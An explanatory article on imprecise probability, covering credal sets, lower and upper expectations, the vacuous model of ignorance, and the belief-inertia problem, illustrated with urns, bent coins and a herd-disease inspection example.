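# Vacuous models and nested sets of probabilities as representations of growing uncertainty

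## Representing uncertainty by a set of probabilities

Imprecise probability is the branch of probability and statistics that represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. A bookmaker with years of results for two football teams might settle on one distribution over win, draw and loss. A visitor who has never heard of either team has no good reason to prefer one distribution to thousands of others, and can keep them all. A larger set represents greater uncertainty, and the largest is the vacuous model, which contains every distribution on a given range of possibilities. In a nested family, each set lies inside the next and is labelled by a number that rises with uncertainty. The imprecise Dirichlet model, which statisticians use to learn proportions from counts, also has a number that governs how imprecise its conclusions are. It appears to be another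 nested family, but whether it is, and how well all these models represent ignorance, depends on definitions that they share.

### Expectations and their bounds

A probability distribution over finitely many outcomes gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. For a quantity that can take any value in an interval, such as the long-run proportion of heads from a bent coin, a probability density replaces these numbers. A density is a curve with a total area of 1 under it, and the area under it over any part of the interval is the probability that the quantity lies in that part. For example, a flat density of height 1 between 0 and 1 gives probability 0.2 to the range from 0.4 to 0.6.

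The expectation of a quantity is its average, weighted by probability. If f(ω) is the value of the quantity f when the outcome is ω, then under a distribution P

E_P(f) = Σ P(ω) f(ω),

with an integral in place of the sum when P has a density. The quantities in question are gambles. A gamble, as Miranda defines it in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, is a bounded function from the possible outcomes to the real numbers, which one can think of as an uncertain reward. Miranda's example is Jack, a finalist in a television contest who draws a ball from an urn and wins 10,000 euros if it is green, 5,000 if it is red and nothing if it is black. Jack has already won 50,000 euros. The detail matters, because the theory measures rewards in units of utility, and money stands in for utility only when the stakes are small beside what a person already has. Events are gambles too: an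 event corresponds to the gamble that pays 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise, and the expectation of that gamble is the probability of the event.

A credal set M is a set of probability distributions that together represent one state of uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee, each of whose members holds one fully definite opinion. The lower and upper expectations of a gamble are the ends of the range of expectations across the set:

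E̲(f) = inf { E_P(f) : P in M }

Ē(f) = sup { E_P(f) : P in M }

"Inf" and "sup" are the minimum and maximum when the set contains distributions that reach them. For an event, the lower and upper expectations are its lower and upper probabilities. The difference Ē(f) − E̲(f) is the imprecision of f, which is zero for every gamble when M has a single member.

One of the two functions is enough to recover the other. Under any single distribution, reversing the sign of every payoff reverses the sign of the expectation, so E_P(−f) = −E_P(f). The largest of the numbers −E_P(f) comes from the distribution that makes E_P(f) smallest. Hence Ē(−f) = −E̲(f), or

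E̲(f) = −Ē(−f).

For events, the same argument makes the lower probability of A equal to 1 minus the upper probability of "not A".

Suppose Jack knows that the urn holds ten balls and has narrowed its contents to two possibilities. Under P₁ there are 5 green, 4 red and 1 black; under P₂ there are 2 green, 3 red and 5 black. Let f be his prize, and let g be a second prize that Miranda's host offers on the same draw. The second prize is worth nothing if the ball is green, 5,000 if it is red and 9,000 if it is black.

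| | Green | Red | Black | Expectation of f | Expectation of g | Expectation of f + g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 7,000 | 2,900 | 9,900 |
| P₂ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3,500 | 6,000 | 9,500 |
| Lower | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3,500 | 2,900 | 9,500 |
| Upper | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 7,000 | 6,000 | 9,900 |

The prize f has lower expectation 3,500 and upper expectation 7,000. The gamble −f has lower expectation −7,000 and upper expectation −3,500, as the formula requires. Each prize alone has an imprecision of more than 3,000 euros, but the two together, shown in the last column, have an imprecision of only 400. The urn composition that makes f poor makes g good, so Jack's doubt about it almost cancels out. Lower expectations therefore do not add up as ordinary expectations do. The lower expectation of a sum is at least the sum of the lower expectations, and is often well above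 it.

Adding mixtures of P₁ and P₂ to the set would change none of these bounds. A mixture gives weight λ to one distribution and 1 − λ to the other, so its expectation for any gamble is the same weighted average of their two expectations and cannot fall outside them. The half-and-half mixture, for instance, gives f an expectation of 5,250, midway between 3,500 and 7,000. The convex hull of M is the set of all mixtures of its members, and Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, points out that a set and its convex hull have the same consequences for behaviour. Miranda (2025), in *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions*, accordingly describes credal sets as usually, though not always, convex.

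Adding mixtures to a set of probabilities can destroy independence. Suppose events X and Y are independent under two distributions, and both events have probability 1/3 under the first and 2/3 under the second. In the equal mixture of these distributions, each event has probability 1/2, but the probability that both occur is 5/18 instead of 1/4, so they are not independent. Someone who wants to say "these events are independent, whatever their probabilities" therefore needs the set without its mixtures.

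Many credal sets are specified by comparing probabilities instead of listing candidate distributions. In Walley's example, a person judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. The distributions that satisfy all three judgements form a triangle. At one corner, a win and a draw each have probability 1/2 and a loss has probability 0. At another, a win has probability 1/2 and the other two results have 1/4 each. At the last corner, all three results are equally probable. Every other member is a mixture of the corners, so checking the corners is enough to find every bound. A win, for example, has lower probability 1/3 and upper probability 1/2. Recording only these intervals for each result loses information. A gamble that pays 1 for a win and costs 1 for a draw has lower expectation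 0 over the triangle, but −1/6 over the larger set of all distributions that fit the intervals. This is why the theory works with gambles and sets, and treats intervals for events as a summary.

### Two readings of the bounds

On the betting reading, which Walley (1996) defends in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, the lower expectation of f is the price below which a person is willing to buy f, and the upper expectation is the price above which she is willing to sell it. With the two compositions in the table, Jack would pay anything under 3,500 euros for the draw and would sell it for anything over 7,000. At prices in between, the model does not determine his choice. Bruno de Finetti, who founded the betting account of precise probability, allowed no such gap because he in effect assumed that anyone unwilling to buy at a price must be willing to sell at it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia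 of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* explains.

A person's buying prices must still avoid a sure loss. If Jack offers 5,000 euros for f and 5,500 for g, he pays 10,500 for a pair that can never return more than 10,000. The theory also requires coherence, which means that no buying price may be lower than one to which his other prices already commit him. A set of buying prices is coherent exactly when it consists of the lower expectations of some credal set. On this reading, the credal set is derived from coherent prices, and there is no need to assume that one of its members is the right one.

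The sensitivity-analysis reading assumes that there is one correct distribution, or one prior (a distribution held before seeing the data) that an ideally careful person would hold, and that M is the set of candidates. The bounds give the range of answers across these candidates. Statisticians who worry about their choice of prior often work this way.

Walley argues that this second reading is misleading, because in most problems nobody can say what the "underlying" distribution would be, and unnecessary, because buying and selling prices already justify the rules of the theory. He accepts that it suits cases where someone has partial information about a real but unknown probability. Jack's urn is such a case, since the balls have a definite composition, but a single football match is much harder to treat this way. The philosopher Isaac Levi makes a related distinction in *Imprecision and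 Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, where he complains that Bayesians confuse a judgement that ought to be indeterminate with a definite one that is hard to measure.

Choices can sometimes show whether a person's opinion is indeterminate or definite but hidden. In Daniel Ellsberg's problem of 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution supports both preferences for someone who maximises expected winnings, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. A credal set that lets the proportion of blue vary from 0 to 2/3 does support both, if the person ranks bets by their lower expectation. The lower probabilities are 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3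 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than its reputation suggests, and a rival explanation that people suspect whoever offers the bet has an advantage.

The idea is much older than its present name. Jacob Bernoulli and Johann Heinrich Lambert touched on it in the eighteenth century, and De Cooman and Hermans (2008) note in *Imprecise Probability Trees* that George Boole already knew that a probabilistic inference may yield a set of probabilities rather than a single value. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some probabilities cannot be compared in size, and Bernard Koopman later formalized the idea. In 1961, C. A. B. Smith allowed buying and selling prices to differ. Levi developed his theory of convex credal sets from the 1970s, and Peter Williams reworked de Finetti's theory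 with lower and upper expectations in 1975. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) developed these ideas into a full statistical theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* credits the book with much of the popularity of the term "imprecise probability". The technical literature usually calls lower and upper expectations lower and upper "previsions", using de Finetti's word.

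### Learning from evidence

When a person with a single distribution P learns that an event B has happened, Bayes' rule replaces each probability P(A) by P(A and B)/P(B). The standard way to update a credal set is to do this to every member separately:

M given B = { P(· | B) : P in M, P(B) > 0 }.

The new bounds are the minimum and maximum over the updated set. Suppose Jack glimpses the ball and sees only that it is not black. The probability of green rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.9, about 0.56, under P₁, and from 0.2 to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 under P₂. His expected prize becomes about 7,780 euros under P₁ and 7,000 under P₂, so its imprecision falls from 3,500 to about 780 euros. Including mixtures of P₁ and P₂ still doesn't change the bounds. The half-and-half mixture now gives green a probability of 0.5, which is between the two values but closer to the one under P₁, because "not black" was more probable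 under P₁.

The formula drops any member that gave B probability zero, because Bayes' rule would divide by zero. Walley shows that this convention is stronger than coherence requires. When the lower probability of B is zero, coherent prices before the event may put little or no constraint on the prices after it.

New evidence can widen the bounds. Walley describes two tosses of a coin, each of which lands heads with probability exactly 1/2, where the second may depend on the first in any way. It might always copy the first result, for example, or always reverse it. Learning that the second toss landed heads widens the probability that the first did from 1/2 to the whole interval [0, 1]. The first was certainly heads if the second copied it and certainly tails if the second reversed it, and the other members of the set give every probability in between. Learning that the second toss landed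 tails would have the same effect. This widening is called dilation. The philosopher Roger White has argued that it counts against imprecise probabilities, since a person who can foresee being at [0, 1] whatever she hears should apparently be there already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that each member of the set updates correctly, and that the two reports lead to different credal sets even though the interval for the first toss is the same in both. This is a good defence of the updating rule, but the width of an interval is still not a reliable measure of how much a person has learnt.

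### Spread-out distributions and imprecise states

A probability distribution can be very spread out and still be precise. For example, one coin is known to be fair and has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, while another is bent and has never been tossed. A Bayesian who puts a flat density on the bent coin's chance of heads gets a probability of 1/2 for heads on the next toss, because the mean of that density is 1/2. The fair coin also has probability 1/2, so a bet on heads has the same expected value for both coins, although there is plenty of evidence about one and none about the other. Credal sets can represent this difference by assigning the fair coin the single probability 1/2 and the bent coin every probability from 0 to 1.

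Defenders of precise probability answer that the two opinions already differ in how they change with data. With a flat density over the bent coin's chance of heads, seeing one head raises the probability of another from 1/2 to 2/3, while the fair coin's probability stays at 1/2. A density over chances does carry this information, but it does not change the price of a bet on the first toss, so it cannot justify preferring to bet on the fair coin.

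A wide interval does not always mean scanty evidence, either. Walley notes that imprecision can reflect conflict as well as lack of information, as when a credal set includes the definite but different expectations of several experts. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin made a similar point in 1982 with three tennis matches. In the first, the players are known to be evenly matched. In the second, nothing is known about either player. In the third, one player is known to be far better, but nobody can say which. A single distribution would give the player who serves first a 1/2 probability of winning in all three. A credal set separates the even match from the other two, but its bounds are nearly the same for the second and third matches. In the third, the candidate probabilities are near 0 and near 1, and mixtures of them fill in the values between. Gärdenfors and Sahlin therefore attached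 a degree of reliability to each distribution and kept only those above a chosen threshold, so a lower threshold leaves a larger set.

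## The vacuous model on a bounded set

Suppose a person knows only that an uncertain quantity x lies in a bounded set U. The vacuous model on U is the set of all probability distributions that give probability one to U. These include distributions that spread probability evenly over U, concentrate it at one end, or put all of it on a single point. Martin (2023), in *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, III. Marginalization*, finds "every prior" a more accurate description of this situation than "no prior", which statisticians often use, because a person without information cannot rule out any distribution.

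The bounds of the model are simple:

E̲(f) = inf { f(x) : x in U }

Ē(f) = sup { f(x) : x in U }

An expectation is a weighted average of the values that f takes on U, so it cannot lie below the smallest of them or above the largest. A distribution with all its probability on one point x has expectation f(x), so the set's lower and upper expectations are the smallest and largest values of f on U. De Cooman and Hermans note that the lower and upper expectations of any coherent model lie between these two values, so no coherent model that gives U probability 1 can be more imprecise.

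If an event happens at some points of U but not at others, its lower probability is 0 and its upper probability is 1. Both are 1 for an event that happens at every point of U, and 0 for an event that happens at none.

Troffaes and Gosling (2011) work with such a quantity in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*. A herd of 250 animals arrives at a border, and each animal independently has the same probability r of carrying an exotic disease. Such outbreaks are so rare that hardly anything is known about r except that it is very small. Suppose the officials are sure only that r is at most 0.001, so that U = [0, 0.001].

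| Gamble or event | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| r itself (its mean) | 0 | 0.001 |
| r is at most 0.0002 | 0 | 1 |
| r is between 0.0004 and 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |
| r is at most 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| r is above 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected number of infected animals, 250r | 0 | 0.25 |
| Probability of at least one infected animal, 1 − (1 − r)^250 | 0 | 0.22 |

The last row shows that a model can be vacuous about r and still be informative about the herd. In Troffaes and Gosling's example, failing to detect an infected herd at inspection loses 10 million units of utility. If nobody tests the herd, the expected loss from an outbreak is between 0 and about 2.2 million. That upper bound comes entirely from the claim that r cannot exceed 0.001.

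### Densities instead of all distributions

Troffaes and Gosling use a slightly smaller set, which contains only the densities over r that are zero outside an interval [0, h]. It has no distributions concentrated on a single point, so the derivation above needs another step. For example, the expected number of infected animals, 250r, is largest at r = 0.001, where it equals 0.25. A flat density between 0.0009 and 0.001 gives it an expectation of 0.2375, and one between 0.00099 and 0.001 gives 0.24875. Narrower intervals bring the expectation arbitrarily close to 0.25, so the supremum is still 0.25, although no density reaches it.

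The same step works for any continuous f. Such a function stays within any chosen tolerance of its maximum on some interval around the point where it is largest, so the expectation of f under a density confined to that interval is within the same tolerance of the maximum. Densities concentrated near the minimum give the lower bound.

The step can fail when f is discontinuous. Suppose a bet pays 1 if r is exactly 0.0005 and 0 otherwise. A distribution concentrated on 0.0005 gives this bet an expectation of 1. Every density gives it an expectation of 0, because a density assigns no probability to any single point. Allowing only densities therefore lowers the upper expectation from 1 to 0. The step still works for some discontinuous gambles, such as a bet that pays 1 if r is at most 0.0002 and 0 otherwise, because a density can put all its probability on the interval where the bet pays 1.

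The densities also fail when U is a single point. The area under a curve over one point is zero, so no density exists there and the set is empty. Yet a person who knows r exactly has no uncertainty, so this should be the model's simplest case. If all distributions are allowed, the set has one member and the imprecision of every gamble is zero. In a footnote, Troffaes and Gosling offer a larger set that includes the missing distributions, and remark that these make no difference because all the functions in their problem are continuous. That is right for every h above zero, but not for h = 0.

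### Two meanings of "outside"

The phrase "total ignorance outside a bounded set" fits the vacuous model only if "outside" means "apart from". A person who holds the model is certain that the truth lies in U but knows nothing about where in U it lies. Every member of the set of probabilities gives probability zero to the region beyond U, so losses there do not affect the bounds.

If "outside" refers to that region instead, the phrase describes a very different state of mind. The person now has a definite opinion about what happens within U and no idea what happens beyond it. One way to model this is to fix a density p on U, give it weight 1 − ε, and let the remaining probability ε fall anywhere outside U. The upper expectation becomes

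Ē(f) = (1 − ε) E_p(f) + ε sup { f(x) : x outside U }.

Troffaes and Gosling report an exercise from late 2009 in which British government experts considered the possible arrival of an unknown animal disease, which could cost anywhere from £0.5 billion to £6 billion. The vacuous model on that range gives the same bounds for the expected cost. A flat density on the range has a mean of £3.25 billion. If 1% of the probability is moved to £1,000 billion, the expected cost rises to about £13 billion. If it is moved to a million billion pounds, the expected cost rises to about £10,000 billion. Without a ceiling on the cost, the upper expectation is infinite, however small ε is.

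Gambles are bounded by definition, so a cost with no ceiling is not a gamble, although Miranda mentions extensions of the theory to unbounded quantities. Imposing a ceiling makes the upper expectation finite, but its value then depends largely on the ceiling. With a ceiling of £10,000 billion, the 1% outside U contributes £100 billion and the density inside U only about £3 billion. The infection probability is easier to handle because r cannot exceed 1 and an outbreak costs at most 10 million. A 1% probability outside U = [0, 0.001] can therefore add at most 100,000 to the expected cost.

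### Comparison with a uniform density

The traditional way to express ignorance over U is a uniform density. This follows the principle of indifference, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used widely and under which several possibilities should have equal probability if there is no reason to favour any of them. On U = [0, 0.001], the uniform density gives r a mean of 0.0005 and a probability of 0.2 of being at most 0.0002. These answers are definite, even though the density is meant to express ignorance. *Frameworks for prior-free posterior probabilistic inference* (2014) objects that no single prior can represent total ignorance, because every prior fixes the relative weight of any two points.

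The answers also depend on the scale. Suppose the officials also know that r is at least 0.0001. They can describe this with r, which lies between 0.0001 and 0.001, or with 1/r, the number of animals for each one that carries the disease, which lies between 1,000 and 10,000. A uniform density over r gives "r is at most 0.0002" a probability of 11%, while a uniform density over 1/r gives it 56%. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) uses the example of a cube whose side has an unknown length. If the length has a uniform distribution, the volume does not, so a person who doesn't know the length seems to know something about the volume. The vacuous model gives "r is at most 0.0002" the interval [0, 1] on either scale. Its bounds depend only on which values are possible, and a change of scale relabels those values without adding or removing any.

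With finitely many possibilities, the trouble with equal probabilities is that they depend on how finely one divides the possibilities. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) considers two options in two possible states of the world. The first option is worth 8 in state S₁ and 2 in state S₂, and the second is worth 1 and 7. With equal probabilities, the first has expected value 5 and the second 4. Splitting S₂ into two states that differ only in an irrelevant detail gives each of the three states probability 1/3. The expected values become 4 and 5, so the preference reverses. Under the vacuous model, the first option minus the second has lower expectation −5 and upper expectation 7, both before and after the split.

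When a problem has a natural scale and a natural list of possibilities, a person who knows them is not wholly ignorant about the problem. A defender of uniform distributions therefore can't appeal to them to represent complete ignorance, even if most problems have them. Statisticians have also proposed other rules for choosing a prior that carries no information, such as maximising entropy or requiring the prior to stay the same under certain transformations. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, say that it has proved difficult to find one standard prior that satisfies all the desirable principles.

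### The symmetry and embedding principles

Two principles support the vacuous model. Under the symmetry principle, a person who is ignorant about which outcome will occur has no reason to favour one over another, so swapping the outcomes should not change her model. Under the embedding principle, the probability of an event should not depend on the list of possibilities that contains it. Walley motivates the second principle with a bag of marbles of unknown colours. Before drawing a marble, a person may not know which colours are possible, and the probability she gives to red should not depend on how many other colours she lists.

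A uniform distribution satisfies the symmetry principle but violates the embedding principle, because red has probability 1/2 if the list is "red, other" and 1/3 if it is "red, blue, other". The vacuous model satisfies both principles. It satisfies symmetry because swapping outcomes within U leaves the set of all distributions on U unchanged. It satisfies embedding because red has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1 on any list that includes red and at least one other outcome.

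Walley proved in his 1991 book that, for finitely many outcomes, the vacuous model is the only coherent model that satisfies both symmetry and embedding. By symmetry, n outcomes all have the same lower probability, which is at most 1/n because the lower probabilities of separate outcomes cannot add up to more than 1. By embedding, this number must stay the same as the list of outcomes grows, and the only lower probability that is at most 1/n for every n is 0. An event made up of several outcomes also has lower probability 0, because a long enough list contains any number of separate events of the same size. The opposite event has lower probability 0 for the same reason, so the original event has upper probability 1.

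Symmetry alone does not determine the model. De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry*, point out that the six faces of a die about which nothing is known can share any lower probability from 0 to 1/6. The value 1/6 expresses a belief that the die is fair, and 0 expresses complete ignorance. Their coin example shows how these beliefs affect choices. One gamble wins a euro on heads and loses a euro on tails, and a second gamble does the reverse. Someone who knows that the coin is fair is indifferent between them, so adding ten cents to the first gamble makes her choose it. For someone who knows nothing about the coin, the first gamble with the extra ten cents, minus the second, is worth 2.10 euros on heads and −1.90 euros on tails. The lower expectation of this difference is −1.90, so she is still undecided.

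De Cooman and Miranda also give an argument that covers infinite sets such as [0, 0.001]. They require the model to stay valid under every transformation of the outcomes, including those that send all outcomes to the same point. Suppose a person accepts a gamble that loses money at some point x₀. Under the transformation that sends every outcome to x₀, she must also accept a gamble that loses money whatever happens. To avoid this, she can accept only gambles that never lose, which is the vacuous model. This requirement is stronger than ordinary symmetry, and someone who requires only that the model stay valid when outcomes are swapped need not accept it.

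The argument also relies on interpreting the bounds in terms of betting. De Cooman and Miranda acknowledge that if the set instead contains candidates for one correct opinion, and the evidence is symmetrical, then the correct opinion must be symmetrical too. Every candidate must then be symmetrical, which for a die leaves only the uniform distribution. This conclusion does not apply to an unknown physical chance, because a person's ignorance does not make a bent coin land heads half the time.

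Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, reaches a similar view without using sets of distributions. Norton argues that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance, and that in that state an uncertain outcome and each of its uncertain parts should have the same degree of belief. The vacuous model likewise assigns [0, 1] to both "r is at most 0.0005" and "r is at most 0.0002", although the second is only part of the first.

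These results make the vacuous model a good representation of ignorance about where in U the truth lies, at least under the betting interpretation. Its inability to learn from data is a serious drawback.

### The boundary of U

The vacuous model satisfies the embedding principle only for events that are neither certain nor impossible on U. For example, the event "r is at most 0.001" has probability 1 on U = [0, 0.001], but its lower probability falls to 0 if U grows to [0, 0.002]. The principle therefore does not support the choice of U.

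That choice is a strong claim. An official who holds the vacuous model on [0, 0.001] will pay any price below 1 for a bet that returns 1 if r is at most 0.001, but nothing for the same bet with the threshold lowered to 0.000999. It is hard to imagine evidence about cattle that would justify both attitudes. The upper bounds are also sensitive to the boundary. With U = [0, 0.002], the upper probability of at least one infected animal rises from 22% to 39%.

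Experience with animal diseases gives reason to worry. Troffaes and Gosling mention bluetongue. When they wrote, outbreaks were expected every couple of years in some European countries where the disease had been considered extremely unlikely until a few years earlier. The experts' highest figure for an unknown disease, £6 billion, is not far above the more than £5 billion of public money spent on BSE, or "mad cow disease".

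One reply is to use only boundaries that nobody disputes, such as a maximum of 1 for a probability or 250 for the number of infected animals in a herd of 250. But the model then gives almost no information about the herd. On U = [0, 1], the probability of at least one infected animal can be anything from 0 to 1, and the expected cost of an outbreak can be anything from 0 to 10 million.

Another reply is that a uniform density on U excludes the same values and adds further assumptions. This counts against the uniform density, but other precise priors don't exclude those values. Troffaes and Gosling also try beta distributions, a standard family of densities on the whole range from 0 to 1. One of these, with a mean of 0.0002, gives a probability of about 5% to values of r above 0.001. The vacuous model on [0, 0.001] gives those values probability zero, so the beta prior is more cautious on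 this point.

A better defence is to state the boundary as an explicit assumption. The claim "if r is at most 0.001, the expected cost of an outbreak is at most 2.2 million" is true in the example whatever r turns out to be, and anyone who doubts the condition knows which assumption to challenge. The official can then repeat the calculation for larger and larger sets U to see how quickly the bounds loosen.

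## Why a vacuous model cannot learn from data

Under the vacuous model, collecting data rarely gives an official tighter bounds than U alone provides. Suppose a bent coin has an unknown chance θ of landing heads, and a person holds the vacuous model on U = [0, 1]. The coin then lands heads in all of 100 tosses. Most people would now be almost certain of another head, but the vacuous model still gives it a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1.

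The quickest proof uses distributions that put all their probability on one value of θ. The distribution concentrated on θ = 0.2, for example, gives 100 heads a probability of 0.2^100, which is not zero, so Bayes' rule applies. After the update it still puts all its probability on 0.2, and another head still has probability 0.2. The same holds for every value of θ above 0. Only the distribution concentrated on θ = 0 is eliminated, because it gives 100 heads a probability of zero.

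The result does not depend on these dogmatic priors, under which a person is certain of θ at the start and has nothing to learn.

### Priors that learn too slowly

The beta densities, up to a constant, have the form

θ^(st − 1) (1 − θ)^(s(1 − t) − 1),

where t is the mean, between 0 and 1, and s is a positive number that measures the strength of the prior. The flat density has t = 1/2 and s = 2. Every beta density gives some probability to every interval of values of θ, so none of them is dogmatic.

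If the chance of heads is θ, a particular sequence with h heads in n tosses has probability θ^h (1 − θ)^(n − h). Multiplying the density by this number gives another beta density, with strength n + s and mean

(h + st)/(n + s).

This mean is the new probability of heads on the next toss. The prior therefore works like a record of s earlier tosses, of which st were heads. After 100 heads in 100 tosses, the probability of another head is (100 + st)/(100 + s). Here it is for priors with t = 0.2:

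| Strength s | Before any toss | After 100 heads | After 10,000 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.984 | 0.9998 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.992 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.208 | 0.600 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 0.2001 | 0.208 |

As s grows, the probability of another head after 100 heads tends to t, which can be any number between 0 and 1. The set of all beta priors therefore still gives another head every probability in (0, 1), as it did before the first toss. For example, the prior with t = 0.23 and s = 1,000 gives exactly 0.3. A larger sample changes the numbers in each row, but the set always contains a prior strong enough to outweigh it. Bradley (2022) points out in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that although every prior in this set converges on the true chance of heads as the tosses accumulate, the set as a whole does not.

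### What data can rule out

Let L(θ) be the probability of the observed data when θ is the true value. After the update, the bounds on any gamble that depends on θ are those of the vacuous model on the part of U where L(θ) is above zero. The update leaves a distribution concentrated on a single value unchanged if L is positive there, and it gives no probability to values where L is zero. Data can therefore rule out values in U, but cannot make one remaining value more credible than another. Piatti and colleagues credit Walley's 1991 book with the general result that vacuous priors lead to vacuous posteriors, whatever the type and amount of data.

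Data can sometimes shrink the set of possibilities usefully. Suppose officials know nothing about how many animals are infected in a herd of 250. They test 50 of them with a perfect test and find 3 infected. This narrows the bounds on the number infected in the herd from 0 and 250 to 3 and 203. But the bounds on the 200 untested animals are still 0 and 200, although most people would expect nearly all of them to be healthy. If the test can err in both directions, the bounds for the whole herd also stay at 0 and 250, because the results are then possible whatever the number infected.

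A vacuous model can learn from evidence that refutes a hypothesis, but not from any amount of evidence that only supports it. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, describes an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly one tenth are. If p is the probability that all are green, drawing a green marble changes it to p/(0.1 + 0.9p). A prior of 0.5 rises to 0.91, and one of 0.01 rises to 0.09. But the formula leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and reaches every number in between, so a person who starts with the whole interval [0, 1] ends with the whole interval. This remains true after any number of green draws, with each marble returned to the urn. A single red marble would settle the question, because it is impossible if all the marbles are green.

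In the earlier case of dilation, defenders could say that the two different reports led to different credal sets that gave the same interval. They can't say that here, because although the green draw changes nearly every distribution over the two hypotheses, the set of distributions is exactly the same before and after the draw.

### The argument from belief inertia

Philosophers call this problem belief inertia, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it back at least to a book that Levi published in 1980. As an argument against the vacuous model, it has three premises that cannot all be true:

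1. A person with no evidence about a quantity should hold every prior over it.
2. When evidence arrives, she should update each prior by Bayes' rule and make no other change.
3. A person who starts with no evidence can rationally learn from experience.

The philosopher James Joyce supports the first premise by arguing that any single prior contains definite beliefs and policies for learning that a person without evidence has no right to. The second premise is the standard rule for updating credal sets. The third seems obvious in cases such as a coin landing heads 100 times.

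In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder argues that the problem extends far beyond coins. If a credal set must contain every distribution compatible with the evidence, this should also hold of the set a person would have before any evidence. Some rules constrain that first set. For example, a person who learns that an event has a chance of 0.3 should give it probability 0.3. But such a rule determines only what to believe once the chance is known, and leaves every opinion about the chance open. Physical symmetry does not help either. To conclude that an evenly weighted coin is fair, a person must already believe that its size and the time of day make no difference, and she starts out vacuous about that too. Vallinder concludes that she would remain vacuous about every proposition unless her evidence logically entailed it or its negation.

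Vallinder criticizes the strict requirement that a credal set include every distribution compatible with the evidence, which is not part of imprecise probability as such. Still, inertia is worse for a credal set than for a single prior, because even a single beta prior that changes slowly with new data eventually gets close to the truth.

### Accepting inertia

Joyce accepts the result for the coin. In a passage that Vallinder quotes, Joyce writes that "a prerequisite for learning is to have prior views" about how data should change one's opinions, and that a person in deep ignorance has no such views. Walley was also untroubled, and called vacuous models "rather trivial".

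Bradley defends this position with a prior on which the coin will probably alternate. Suppose the probability is 0.01 that two tosses both land heads, 0.01 that both land tails, and 0.49 for each of the two mixed results. Each toss alone has probability 1/2 of landing heads, but if the first lands heads, the probability that the second does too is only 0.02. A person who knows nothing about how the tosses are related cannot exclude this prior, and so has no reason to treat a run of heads as a sign of more heads.

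This is convincing for someone who does not even know how the evidence bears on the question. It does not apply to the bent coin, where the person knows that each toss has the same chance of heads regardless of earlier tosses. Every prior in the table treats a head as evidence for further heads, yet the set is still inert. Bradley therefore treats inertia as harmless in the first case and as a problem to solve in the second.

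Lassiter (2019) raises a more sweeping objection in *Representing credal imprecision*. Everyone began life with no evidence about almost everything that now interests them. If nobody can learn rationally from that starting point, then hardly any adult belief is rational. This conclusion is much harder to accept than inertia about one odd coin.

### Denying total ignorance

Rinard rejects the first premise. In her main example, a person knows that one urn contains only green marbles and knows nothing about the colours in a second, the mystery urn. The person should be more confident of drawing green from the first urn than from the mystery urn. If every distribution in the person's set must agree with this comparison, none can give green from the mystery urn probability 1, so the interval is not [0, 1]. Rinard excludes (0, 1) as well by adding a third urn with a million marbles, all green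 except one. The person should also be more confident of drawing green from this urn than from the mystery urn, so no distribution can give green from the mystery urn a probability of 0.999999 or more.

The betting interpretation makes this argument seem weaker. Compare a bet that pays 1 for green from the third urn with the same bet on the mystery urn. Under the vacuous model, the first bet minus the second has a lower expectation of −0.000001 and an upper expectation of 0.999999. The person is undecided about swapping the second bet for the first for free, but she would swap if someone paid her slightly more than a millionth of the stake, which a defender of the vacuous model can find acceptable.

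Rinard's urn with two hypotheses is a more serious difficulty for the vacuous model, but a slightly narrower interval restores learning there. Suppose the prior probability that all the marbles are green lies between 0.00001 and 0.99999. Each green draw multiplies the odds by ten, so the lower probability is about 0.5 after five green draws and 0.99999 after ten. If the lower end started at 0.0000000001, ten green draws would raise it only to about 0.5. Rinard admits that any particular endpoint looks arbitrary. She suggests interpreting an interval to mean only that a person definitely rejects the numbers outside it. That makes the endpoints less misleading, but the speed of learning still depends on them.

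### Starting from a smaller set

For the coin, removing extreme values from the starting interval does not help. Joyce mentions, without endorsing, excluding priors that initially give heads an extreme probability and priors that rule out whole intervals of values for θ. Vallinder proves that, for any data and any number inside the starting interval, some beta prior that neither rule excludes has that number as its updated probability of heads.

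If the set contains every beta prior with t between 0.1 and 0.9, the probability of heads lies between 0.1 and 0.9 before the first toss. After 100 heads, priors with a very large s can still give probabilities close to 0.1, while those with a very small s give probabilities close to 1, so the interval is wider than before. Vallinder suggests that it would work instead to keep st and s(1 − t) within a fixed ratio of each other. But their ratio is t/(1 − t), so this restriction also limits t and leaves s free, and Vallinder's own theorem applies to it.

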